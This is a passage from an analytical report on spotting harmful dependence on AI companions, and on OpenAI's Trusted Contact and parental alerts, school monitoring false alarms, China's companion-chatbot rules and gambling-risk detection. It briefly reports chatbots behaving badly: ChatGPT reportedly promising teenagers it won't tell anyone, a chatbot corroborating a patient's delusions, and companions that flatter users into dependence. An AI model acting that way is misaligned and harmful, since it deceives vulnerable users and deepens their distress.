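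| Secrecy about use | For users | Yes | No |
| Long hours with the chatbot | For users | Yes | No |
| Falling grades | No | Yes | Yes |

*AI chatbots and companions*, from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes dependency and social withdrawal as risks. It advises parents to ask children what they do online rather than offering a checklist.

None of the three lists comes with a sensitivity or specificity. The American Psychological Association urges researchers to identify the signals that an attachment has become unhealthy, which suggests that it considers the question open. Common Sense Media acknowledges that no formal long-term research on addiction to AI companions exists and points to similarities with internet addiction. The overlap between the lists is weak evidence that the signs are right, since the organisations may have relied on the same earlier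 work.

The lists also differ in what they are meant to detect. Common Sense Media offers its signs partly to help parents tell whether their child uses a companion at all, which it recommends against for anyone under 18, so the signs don't necessarily indicate harm. Parents who can't see the conversations will also miss some of the signs, such as telling the chatbot deep secrets or developing romantic feelings for a character.

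### Other causes of the same signs

Of the four signs on all three lists, only preferring the chatbot to people relates specifically to chatbots. Depression or bullying could explain the other three, and could also explain poor sleep and falling grades. Many healthy teenagers also stay up later and tell their parents less as they get older.

Secrecy is an especially ambiguous sign. A teenager may hide their chatbot use because they are embarrassed by it or because their parents have banned it. In a family that follows the advice against any use under 18, a child who writes harmless stories with a companion has as much reason to hide it as one who can't stop using it.

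These other problems can also lead children to chatbots. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for the eSafety Commissioner, found that 17% of those with a diagnosed mental health condition had used an AI companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis. Troubled children would therefore be over-represented among companion users even if the companions did no harm.

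Suppose that ten of a school's 1,000 pupils are in a harmful relationship with a chatbot. If eight of those ten have become withdrawn, and so have a fifth of the other pupils, the school has 206 withdrawn pupils, of whom only about 4% are real cases. Looking for several signs together helps less if the signs share a cause. If poor sleep and falling grades were as common as withdrawal in both groups, and the three signs were independent within each group, about 39% of the pupils who showed all three would be real cases. But depression can cause all three. If 5% of the other pupils were depressed and showed every sign, the share would fall to about 9%.

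A parent has less reason than a company to worry about this kind of false alarm, because a child who has become withdrawn and sleepless may need help whatever the cause. But the parent may blame the chatbot when the cause is something else, such as bullying. Taking away the chatbot will not stop the bullying, and the child may lose a source of comfort.

### Teenagers who wrote about their own use

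In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues at Drexel University (2026) studied how teenagers themselves describe the problem. They searched the Character.AI forum on Reddit for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "quit". A language model then picked out posts that appeared to be by 13- to 17-year-olds. On 100 test posts, its judgements agreed with those of one researcher with a kappa of 0.74. It selected 497 posts, and a manual check reduced these to 318, from 291 accounts.

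One researcher coded the posts and discussed the codes with the team along the way. The researchers looked for signs of addiction using the six components of Griffiths's model, which include salience and mood modification. The table gives the most common code for each component.

| Component | Most common code | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustrated about their own use | 60 | 18.9% |
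| Salience | Feels attached to the bots | 43 | 13.5% |
| Withdrawal | Upset by changes to the app | 22 | 6.9% |
| Relapse | Quit and came back | 15 | 4.7% |
| Tolerance | Use began innocently and grew | 13 | 4.1% |
| Mood modification | Uses the app to feel better | 13 | 4.1% |

Some of these codes are loose. A user who complains about an update may be grieving for a lost companion or may just dislike the new filters. Other posts describe clear harm, including skipped classes and meals, lost sleep and neglected friends. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports Namvarpour's view that the patterns of conflict, withdrawal and relapse suggest more than frequent or enthusiastic use. That seems fair for many of these teenagers, but the researchers had searched for posts about addiction, so their sample was bound to include many such cases.

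For the same reason, the percentages are not base rates. The forum has more than 2.5 million members, and the study does not show how many of them are teenagers or how many of those teenagers use the app without trouble. The 4.7% figure may also understate how many overreliant teenagers relapse, because nobody asked the others whether they had. A follow-up study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), analysed far more material, 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, but it has the same limitation because people still chose whether to post.

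Only ten of the 318 posts mentioned that family or friends were worried. The true number of worried families may be much higher, since a teenager asking strangers for help has no particular reason to mention their parents. But 18 posts expressed shame, and some posters said they hid how much they used the app. Friends may notice a change first. One teenager had stopped replying to the friend who introduced them to Character.AI.

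The posts also show how hard it is to tell cause from effect. One teenager had dropped out of school at 15 and seen many therapists before discovering the app, and credited it with changing everything. Another began using it every day while sinking into depression. In both cases, a parent would see trouble at school or low mood alongside heavy chatbot use, but the first teenager's trouble began before the chatbot use. Character.AI has also changed since these posts were written, and began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025.

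### How much parents know

Herbert and colleagues recruited children through their parents and asked both about the child's chatbot use. Among parents whose child had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, 85% knew about it, compared with only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion such as Character.AI. Relying on parents to identify companion users would therefore miss more than half of them, even before anyone asked whether the use was harmful.

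The 43% is based on only about 150 children, so the true figure could plausibly be between 35% and 51%. It may also be too high. The researchers warn that children who hide their companion use from their parents may have hidden it in the survey too, and those children's parents are presumably the least likely to know.

Knowing that a child uses an assistant may not help parents much, because they can be aware that the child uses ChatGPT for homework but not that the child also confides in it. Half of the children who had used an assistant had done so for personal or social reasons, such as getting advice about their health or talking about their feelings.

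Low agreement is normal when researchers ask different people about the same child. *The Validity of the Multi-Informant Approach to Assessing Child and Adolescent Mental Health* (De Los Reyes and colleagues, 2015) pooled 341 studies that compared reports from informants such as parents, teachers and the children themselves. The average correlation between reports was 0.30 for outward problems such as aggression and 0.25 for inward ones such as anxiety and low mood. The correlation for inward problems is only slightly higher than the 0.22 correlation between time spent on ChatGPT and loss of contact with other people in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Emotional overreliance is probably closer to the inward problems, since much of it consists of feelings and private conversations.

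A parent and a teacher can give different accounts of a child and both be right, because the child may behave differently at home and at school. This is a good reason to ask several people, but it also means that no single observer's report is a reliable test.

### Sophie Rottenberg

People close to an adult may not know what that person tells a chatbot, even if they are already worried. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona that acted as a therapist. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says that Rottenberg's parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how much danger she was in. The friend found the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop months after her death.

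Her parents had noticed signs. In the autumn of 2024 she complained of anxiety and disturbed sleep, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She had left her job and was looking for another, and her parents knew her as driven, so her anxiety about her future made sense to them.

Their explanation was reasonable and would probably have been correct for most people in her position. The signs they saw indicated distress, but not suicidal thoughts or how much she was telling ChatGPT. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The case can't establish that, because nobody knows who she would have told without it.

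### What psychiatric records contain

Clinicians see people who are already unwell and record what they learn. The Danish researchers Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients from the psychiatric services of a region of about 1.4 million people. The notes dated from September 2022 to June 2025. Their search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, and two of the researchers read every note the search returned.

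| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 53,974 |
| Patients with at least one matching note | 126 |
| Patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful | 38 |
| Of these, patients with delusions | 11 |
| Patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Patients with an eating disorder | 5 |

The remaining cases involved problems such as mania, obsessions and anxiety. The researchers also found 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as those who used chatbots for company or to learn about their condition.

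The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but this is not the rate of harm. The search could find a patient only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and used one of the search terms in the notes. A note that mentioned only Replika or "an AI" would not match. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so they would have missed many users. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports a 2026 survey in which 77% of American psychologists said that their patients used AI. That figure counts psychologists, not patients, so it isn't directly comparable with the Danish one, but it suggests that use is far more common than the 126 patients with a mention in their notes would imply.

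The figure could also be too high as a measure of harm caused by chatbots. The two readers looked for notes compatible with harm, and nobody could know how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. A patient whose delusions feature ChatGPT might otherwise have had delusions about something else. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians who had treated the patient judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

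Østergaard nevertheless thinks that clinicians should discuss chatbots with their patients and that people with severe mental illness should be cautious about using them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The number of notes describing possible harm rose over the period, but this could be because there was more harm, because more patients used chatbots, or because more clinicians thought chatbot use was worth recording.

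### Knowing the person and asking

Relatives and flatmates have two advantages over a program that scans messages. They know how the person usually behaves, and they can ask what is wrong. If someone chats until three in the morning, a classifier may have no way of telling whether they have always stayed up late, but a sister or flatmate would know. A change in someone's behaviour should be better evidence than the behaviour alone, because it removes the false alarms caused by people who have always been solitary or slept badly.

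It does not remove those caused by a new job, a breakup or the onset of depression. Familiarity can also make an innocent explanation easier to believe, as it did for Rottenberg's parents. And the change may be too slow to stand out. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, notes that some users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Poor sleep, withdrawal and compulsive use may come first, so a relative who notices them could have time to help.

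Asking adds information that neither the outward signs nor the chat log contains. In OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025), the paediatrician Jason Nagata recommends open-ended conversations, which he says allow teenagers to bring up problems they have encountered. A parent could ask what the teenager gets from the chatbot, whether they have tried to stop, and what they have given up for it. The last two questions address overreliance much more directly than a fall in grades does.

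The people in most trouble may not answer honestly. Among the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, 12% wanted to ask about something private or embarrassing and 10% wanted to talk without being judged. A child who turns to a chatbot to avoid a parent's judgement is unlikely to welcome that parent's questions. Adults can decline to discuss it, and someone who lives alone may have nobody around to ask them. A reassuring answer is therefore weak evidence that all is well, especially if the signs persist.

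Clinicians can ask every patient about chatbot use without waiting for a warning sign. The case report on mania suggests asking which chatbots a patient uses, why, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* suggests similar questions and adds some about attachment and the patient's grip on reality. Asking routinely would also fill some of the gaps in records like the Danish ones. But patients may admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they tell it, as *The Parallel Consultation* notes of some reported cases of psychosis. A clinician could ask to read some of the conversation together with the patient.

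The outward signs are too unspecific for screening. A school that reported every withdrawn pupil to a counsellor as a suspected chatbot addict would be wrong about 198 of the 206 in the example above. The signs are better suited to helping a worried parent or doctor find individual cases. An unnecessary question about chatbots takes a few awkward minutes, so a sign that is right 4% of the time can be reason enough to ask, but it is a poor reason to search or confiscate a teenager's phone. Common Sense Media advises parents to agree on a gradual reduction instead of demanding an immediate stop, and the Reddit posts support this. Some teenagers who suddenly lost their chatbot characters described something like bereavement, and a few looked for replacements on other apps.

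## ChatGPT alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Relatives seldom see what someone tells a chatbot, and the company that stores the conversations can't check on the user in person. OpenAI tries to address this by alerting people the user knows. Since September 2025 it has sent alerts to parents of teenagers who use ChatGPT, and since May 2026 it has let adults choose a "trusted contact" to receive them. Software first looks for signs of danger, and people then check what it flags.

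The alerts cover emergencies rather than dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* limits alerts about adults to talk of suicide that indicates a serious safety concern. Alerts to parents may also cover self-harm, eating disorders and violent threats. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for ten hours a day and has stopped seeing friends would trigger neither kind of alert unless one of these dangers also came up.

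### How Trusted Contact works

An adult user names one other adult as their trusted contact in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else. Either can end the arrangement at any time.

The alert process starts only if OpenAI's software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT then tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the case. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under one hour (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

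If the reviewers agree that what the software flagged is concerning, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. The message discloses only that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI encourages the contact to check in, but adds that its systems may have misread the user and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe.

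Few people may know that they can sign up. A reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may recommend the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts, but the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

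### Alerts to parents

To receive alerts about a teenager, a parent has to create an account and link it to the child's. *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (Jackson, 2025) describes a similar sequence of automated detection followed by review. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to cases in which it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). A month later, it added eating disorders (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

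A teenager whose parents have not linked an account gets no such protection. Consumer Reports notes that a child can also open a second account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI tries to recognise minors who register as adults by looking at how they use the service. But in the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after the testers told ChatGPT they were 13.

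### What a second stage of review gains and costs

Human review can turn mostly wrong flags into alerts that are more often right than wrong. The hypothetical software described earlier flags 900 real cases and 9,990 other people in every million users. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false flags, 810 alerts would be right and about 500 would be wrong.

| Per million users | Software alone | After human review |
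|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 900 | 810 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Real cases missed | 100 | 190 |
| Share that are right | 8% | 62% |

The share rises so steeply because the likelihood ratios of the two stages multiply. Before any test, the odds that a user is a real case are 1 to 999. The software's likelihood ratio is 90 and the reviewers' is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, so the odds after both stages are

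(1 / 999) × 90 × 18 = 1.62,

or about 62%. The price is that reviewers dismiss 90 of the people whom the software had correctly flagged.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the software's, which is doubtful when both read the same conversation. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the false flags, about 2,000 false alerts would go out and 29% of alerts would be right. If they recognised half, 14% would be right. Dependence between the errors could also make alerts more accurate, since the software probably finds the explicit real cases, and reviewers may dismiss fewer than 90 of those.

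OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If all of them were covered and the figures in the table applied to one week, reviewers would receive about 13 million flagged cases. At five minutes per case, the reviews would take 1.1 million hours, or a full working week for 27,000 people. Reviewers would send nearly 1.6 million alerts, and about 600,000 of them would be wrong.

OpenAI calls its reviewers a small team, so it must send them far fewer cases. For adults, the feature covers only people who enrol, and the software may flag only the most serious conversations. Suppose 1% of users had a trusted contact and the software flagged 0.15% of those users each week, the share OpenAI estimated in 2025 to show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 18,000 cases a week, enough work for about 38 people. Meeting the one-hour target would take more people, because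 they would have to cover nights and sudden peaks.

Low enrolment would also limit the alerts to very few of the people who need them. If 1% of those in danger had a contact, the two stages together would produce a correct alert for about eight in every 1,000. Better software could raise that to at most ten.

Human review doesn't reduce false alarms in the messages users receive, because ChatGPT sends them before a person has checked the flag. In the example, 9,990 people per million who were not in danger would learn that OpenAI might contact someone about them, although only about 500 of their contacts would be alerted. The early notice clearly benefits people who are in danger by giving them a chance to call the contact themselves. The others may first learn from it that a stranger might read what they wrote.

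### Two alerts in 450 prompts

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many alerts it sends, how many are wrong or what happens to people afterwards. It told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. In October 2026 it released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article on 凤凰网 based on Reuters reporting, describes the report's figures for average daily use and the share of teenagers who stopped after a break reminder, but mentions no count of alerts.

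The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the parental alerts from outside OpenAI. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that in another part of the testing, 450 prompts led to two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating. No further alert followed either one as the sensitive conversations continued.

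Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The alerts' sensitivity can't be calculated as two in 251, or 0.8%, because a prompt can justify showing a hotline number without justifying a message to a parent. There were also fewer accounts than prompts, and a parent may need only one alert about each child.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the alerts were active. It checks a parent's identity before it links the accounts, which can take several hours, and it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That doesn't establish that the alerts were active, since "several hours" could easily mean more than three.

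The institute suspects that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. Its results fit both that explanation and OpenAI's, because an account with weeks of history has also had weeks to become active. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by linking new accounts, using them only for homework for two weeks, and then sending an explicit message about suicide.

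If a user's history does affect the alerts, the software follows a rule like the one Nguyen and colleagues recommend for overreliance, which is to wait for a pattern. Waiting makes sense for a condition that develops over months, but it is much harder to justify in an emergency. The rule would have suited the case of Adam Raine, whose parents count 377 flagged messages, but it would fail a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night they plan to act.

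The institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full control over its results. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on the parental controls that it criticises. The test was designed to find missed cases and provides almost no evidence about false alarms. To measure those, testers would have to send harmless messages that look alarming, such as song lyrics, history essays and dark short stories.

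### False alarms in school monitoring software

Schools have more experience with this kind of alert. Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, that thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Lawrence Public Schools, a district in Kansas, says Gaggle combines artificial intelligence with trained reviewers, so its alerts, like OpenAI's, go out after a second check.

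Gaggle sent the Lawrence district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 caused by homework. So only a little over a third were right, well below the 62% in the example. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff called photography students to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures, and the students had to use backup copies to show that the software was mistaken.

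These are the best available figures from ordinary use, but they are only a rough guide to ChatGPT's alerts. Gaggle also looks for bullying, drugs and nudity, which may be easier to confuse with innocent material than a suicide plan is. The officials' verdicts may also be wrong, since a pupil could persuade them that a justified concern was unfounded. Nobody checked the pupils Gaggle did not flag, so its sensitivity is unknown. Homework is likely to cause false alarms on ChatGPT too, because nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or similar practical purposes in a given week, according to OpenAI.

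Keyword matching can be much worse. Lawrence's previous filter kept running after Gaggle's launch and produced 546,572 detections for review, most of them false, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*. Gaggle reduced the alerts to a number that staff could read, but still sent more than they were prepared for.

The number of alerts varies greatly between districts. *Schools use AI to monitor kids* reports that Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, within a year, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four students. Staff there questioned one girl about a short story with a mildly violent scene. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or about one a year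 for every 800 students.

The Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. That ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because the alert itself may have influenced the decision to send a child to hospital. A hospital stay also doesn't prove that the child benefited. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

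Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and some of those alerts may well have saved a life. But *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that no independent study has shown a measurable fall in student suicides or violence, and that a 2023 review by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Whether the alerts work remains an open question, since a programme can save a few lives without measurably changing a district's statistics.

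### Trust, candour and unsafe homes

The harm a false alert does depends on who receives it. A friend who phones to ask how someone is doing causes only a moment's embarrassment. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged in a school chat. Her mother says she was strip-searched and spent a night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended.

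By the earlier threshold rule, alerts that are right 62% of the time do more good than harm if a false alert is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a correct one is good. If only 14% of alerts are right, a false alert must be less than a sixth as bad. An unnecessary phone call from a chosen friend probably meets even the stricter condition if such calls sometimes prevent a suicide, but it is unknown whether they do. Arthur Evans, the American Psychological Association's chief executive, supports Trusted Contact, arguing that social connection protects people in distress, but evidence about connection in general doesn't show that a message from a company has the same effect.

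Clinicians who spoke to NPR saw some value in the feature but worried about who would use it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, had held focus groups in which people who live with suicidal thoughts wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, because those who seriously consider suicide often believe they are a burden. If she is right, enrolment will be lowest among people whose families have no other way of finding out. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

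Alerts may also lead people to hide what they feel. If one in five of the 1,000 people in danger stopped mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, the correct alerts in the example would fall from 810 to 648. Those 200 people would also stop seeing the crisis hotline numbers that ChatGPT gives to people who mention suicide. No one seems to have measured whether this happens. OpenAI could measure it by introducing alerts to randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing how often their members mention suicide.

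Privacy advocates have raised the same concern about schools. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology says monitoring has made police access to students' lives routine, even at home. Teen Vogue's *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges* describes the worry that such tools stifle students' speech. Current and former students sued the Lawrence school district over what they call "drag-net searches" of protected expression, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance*. The district later dropped the monitoring program Gaggle but adopted another.

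Trusted Contact avoids part of this objection because adults opt in and choose who gets the alerts. Teenagers have less control, and some get misleading assurances. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that ChatGPT promises teenagers in these conversations that it won't tell anybody. A teenager who believed that promise and then faced a worried parent might not confide in ChatGPT or the parent after that.

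Even a correct alert can endanger a teenager with an abusive parent. OpenAI defends its slow identity checks by citing the risk of connecting a teenager to the wrong parent or "a bad actor". The checks can confirm that an adult is the child's parent, but not that the child is safe with them. Leaving the transcript out of the alert gives limited protection, since a parent who learns that suicide came up can demand to see the phone. OpenAI could reduce the danger by letting teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and by having reviewers check for signs of abuse before alerting anyone at home.

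## China's duty to detect dependence and the precedent of online gambling

OpenAI's alerts are voluntary, but Chinese law requires companies that offer AI companions to respond to signs of danger and of dependence. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that they target emotional dependency itself, whether or not a chatbot says anything harmful. Online gambling operators in some countries already have a similar duty, and researchers have tested detectors of problem gambling against customers' self-reports.

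### What the Chinese Measures require

The Measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research as exempt unless they involve such interaction. A general assistant that someone confides in every night is therefore a borderline case.

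The table shows what a provider must do when it finds various signs.

| What the provider finds | Required response |
|---|---|
| Extreme mood swings | Generate calming messages and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, or of a major financial loss | Intervene, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| A tendency towards excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user, with a pop-up or similar notice, that the replies come from an AI |
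| Each two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time |
| A user who is under 18 | Switch to a mode for minors or take other prescribed measures, and offer a way to appeal |

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but in the full translation it applies to everyone. Providers can therefore apply it by timing use, without detecting dependence. It will miss people who open the app thirty times a day for a few minutes, even though the survey by Milton and colleagues found that frequency was much more closely related to self-described dependence than session length was.

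The response to dependence is the mildest in the table apart from the time reminder. A mistaken pop-up wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, so a detector whose flags are mostly wrong might still be acceptable if the pop-up did some good. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, the Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect people who clearly know they are talking to a machine to be much less likely to become dependent. They cite no study for this, and many people who feel addicted to companion apps already know they are talking to a machine.

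Contacting a relative is far more intrusive. Providers must ask users for their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they register, whereas OpenAI's Trusted Contact is opt-in. The Measures also don't require a person to check a flag before the provider contacts anyone.

Other provisions restrict the product itself and do not require providers to work out which users are in trouble. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, flatter users in ways that induce dependence and damage their real relationships, or keep talking to delay a user who wants to leave.

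### Personal data and penalties

Providers must encrypt conversations or protect them in similar ways, let users copy and delete them, and not share them with third parties unless the user agrees or the law allows it. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations. The consent rule protects users, but it could make detectors harder to improve, because conversations that show dependence are likely to contain sensitive information. Users who delete old chats also remove records that might show a pattern of dependence.

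Where no other law sets a penalty, authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and have the provider suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, authorities can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The maximum fine, about $30,000, is trivial for a large technology company, so the power to close a service is the more serious threat.

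### How the duty to assess dependence changed

The draft of December 2025 was more explicit about detection. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, providers had to be able to recognise a user's state and assess their emotions and degree of dependence, while protecting their privacy. If a user showed extreme emotions or addiction, the provider had to intervene. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human operator had to take over the conversation.

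The final text drops the general duty to assess every user's emotions and level of dependence. Providers must instead identify "safety risks" promptly and send the dependence reminder when they discover a tendency towards dependence. They must also be able to warn of excessive dependence, so they almost certainly have to do some looking for it. But the Measures don't specify how hard they must look, or whether dependence without any immediate danger counts as a safety risk.

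A duty to intervene and contact someone also replaced the human takeover. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) attributes such changes to the difficulty of applying the draft on a large scale. Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) cites another objection to the takeover, from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Dropping the takeover avoids that danger but also removes a chance for a person to notice that the software was wrong.

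The final version added the fines. Compared with the draft, it gives providers a vaguer duty to detect dependence but a somewhat stronger reason to avoid breaking the rules.

### No standard of accuracy

The Measures set no minimum sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value, and do not define excessive dependence in a way that could serve as a reference standard. A provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the provider identifies and handles users in extreme situations, but not how often it is wrong. Dependence is not among the listed topics, though regulators can ask about other matters.

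A technical standard could fill some of these gaps. Singer and Sheehan report that the standards committee TC260 invited proposals for one while the rules were still in draft. One proposal, by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, would count a dialogue as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the AI actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it responds in a structured empathetic style. This would help decide which conversations the rules cover, but not which users are dependent. When the Measures took effect, an official at a national standards institute told Economic Information Daily that supporting standards still needed work (*New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

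California's SB 243 has a similar gap. From July 2027 it requires companion chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. It does not require them to report false alarms or missed cases.

### The withdrawal of companion features

Three of China's largest AI apps removed their customisable characters around the time the Measures took effect. *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard, 2026) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen scheduled the removal of humanlike and user-created characters for 10 July and the rest for 15 July, and that ByteDance's Doubao scheduled the removal of its whole feature for 15 July. The removals affected tutors and other named assistants as well as companions.

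The rules were very probably the main reason for the closures. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", but the dates match, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Chinese state media confirmed the closures were about compliance. The duty to detect dependence may not have been the decisive part of the rules, since the companies could equally have been worried about minors using virtual partners, about training data, or about being held responsible for characters that users had built. Maynard notes that Shanghai's internet regulator had also removed more than 14,000 user-built chatbots in an enforcement campaign.

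ByteDance also stayed in the companion business. Its notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). A separate app may make compliance easier, because the company can require registration, age checks and monitoring there without imposing them on everyone who uses its main assistant.

The closures were abrupt and affected dependent and contented users alike. Qwen's users lost access to their earlier conversations, and some people protested about lost chat histories.

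### How gambling operators look for customers at risk

Gambling companies have done this kind of detection for longer. Britain's Gambling Commission requires online operators to monitor customers for signs of harm, using indicators that include spending, time spent gambling and changes in behaviour. Germany's 2021 gambling treaty requires an automated system for early detection of customers at risk of addiction. Neither requirement sets a minimum sensitivity or positive predictive value.

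The usual indicators come from the customer's account. Operators look for large, frequent or rising deposits, and for chasing losses, which means betting more to win back lost money. Chasing can show up as a new deposit minutes after the balance reaches zero, or as a sudden increase in stakes after a losing run. Operators also look for long sessions, late-night gambling and cancelled withdrawals.

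Each of these indicators can have an innocent explanation. A nurse on late shifts may gamble at three in the morning because that is when she gets home, and a wealthy customer may easily afford a large deposit. Operators therefore usually combine many indicators in one score.

### Testing gambling models against self-reports

In *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec*, Murch, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) tested such scores on 9,145 customers of Quebec's state-owned gambling site. The customers completed the Problem Gambling Severity Index, nine questions about the past year, such as whether they had bet more than they could afford to lose. They also let the researchers use their account records for the same year. The researchers derived 144 variables from these records and compared six machine-learning methods.

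The best model had an area under the curve of 0.84 for customers who scored at least 5 on the questionnaire, and 0.83 for those who scored at least 8, the usual threshold for problem gambling. Both figures are better than the Allegheny tool's 0.76. The most useful variables included how often people bet, how much their betting varied and how often they returned to the site.

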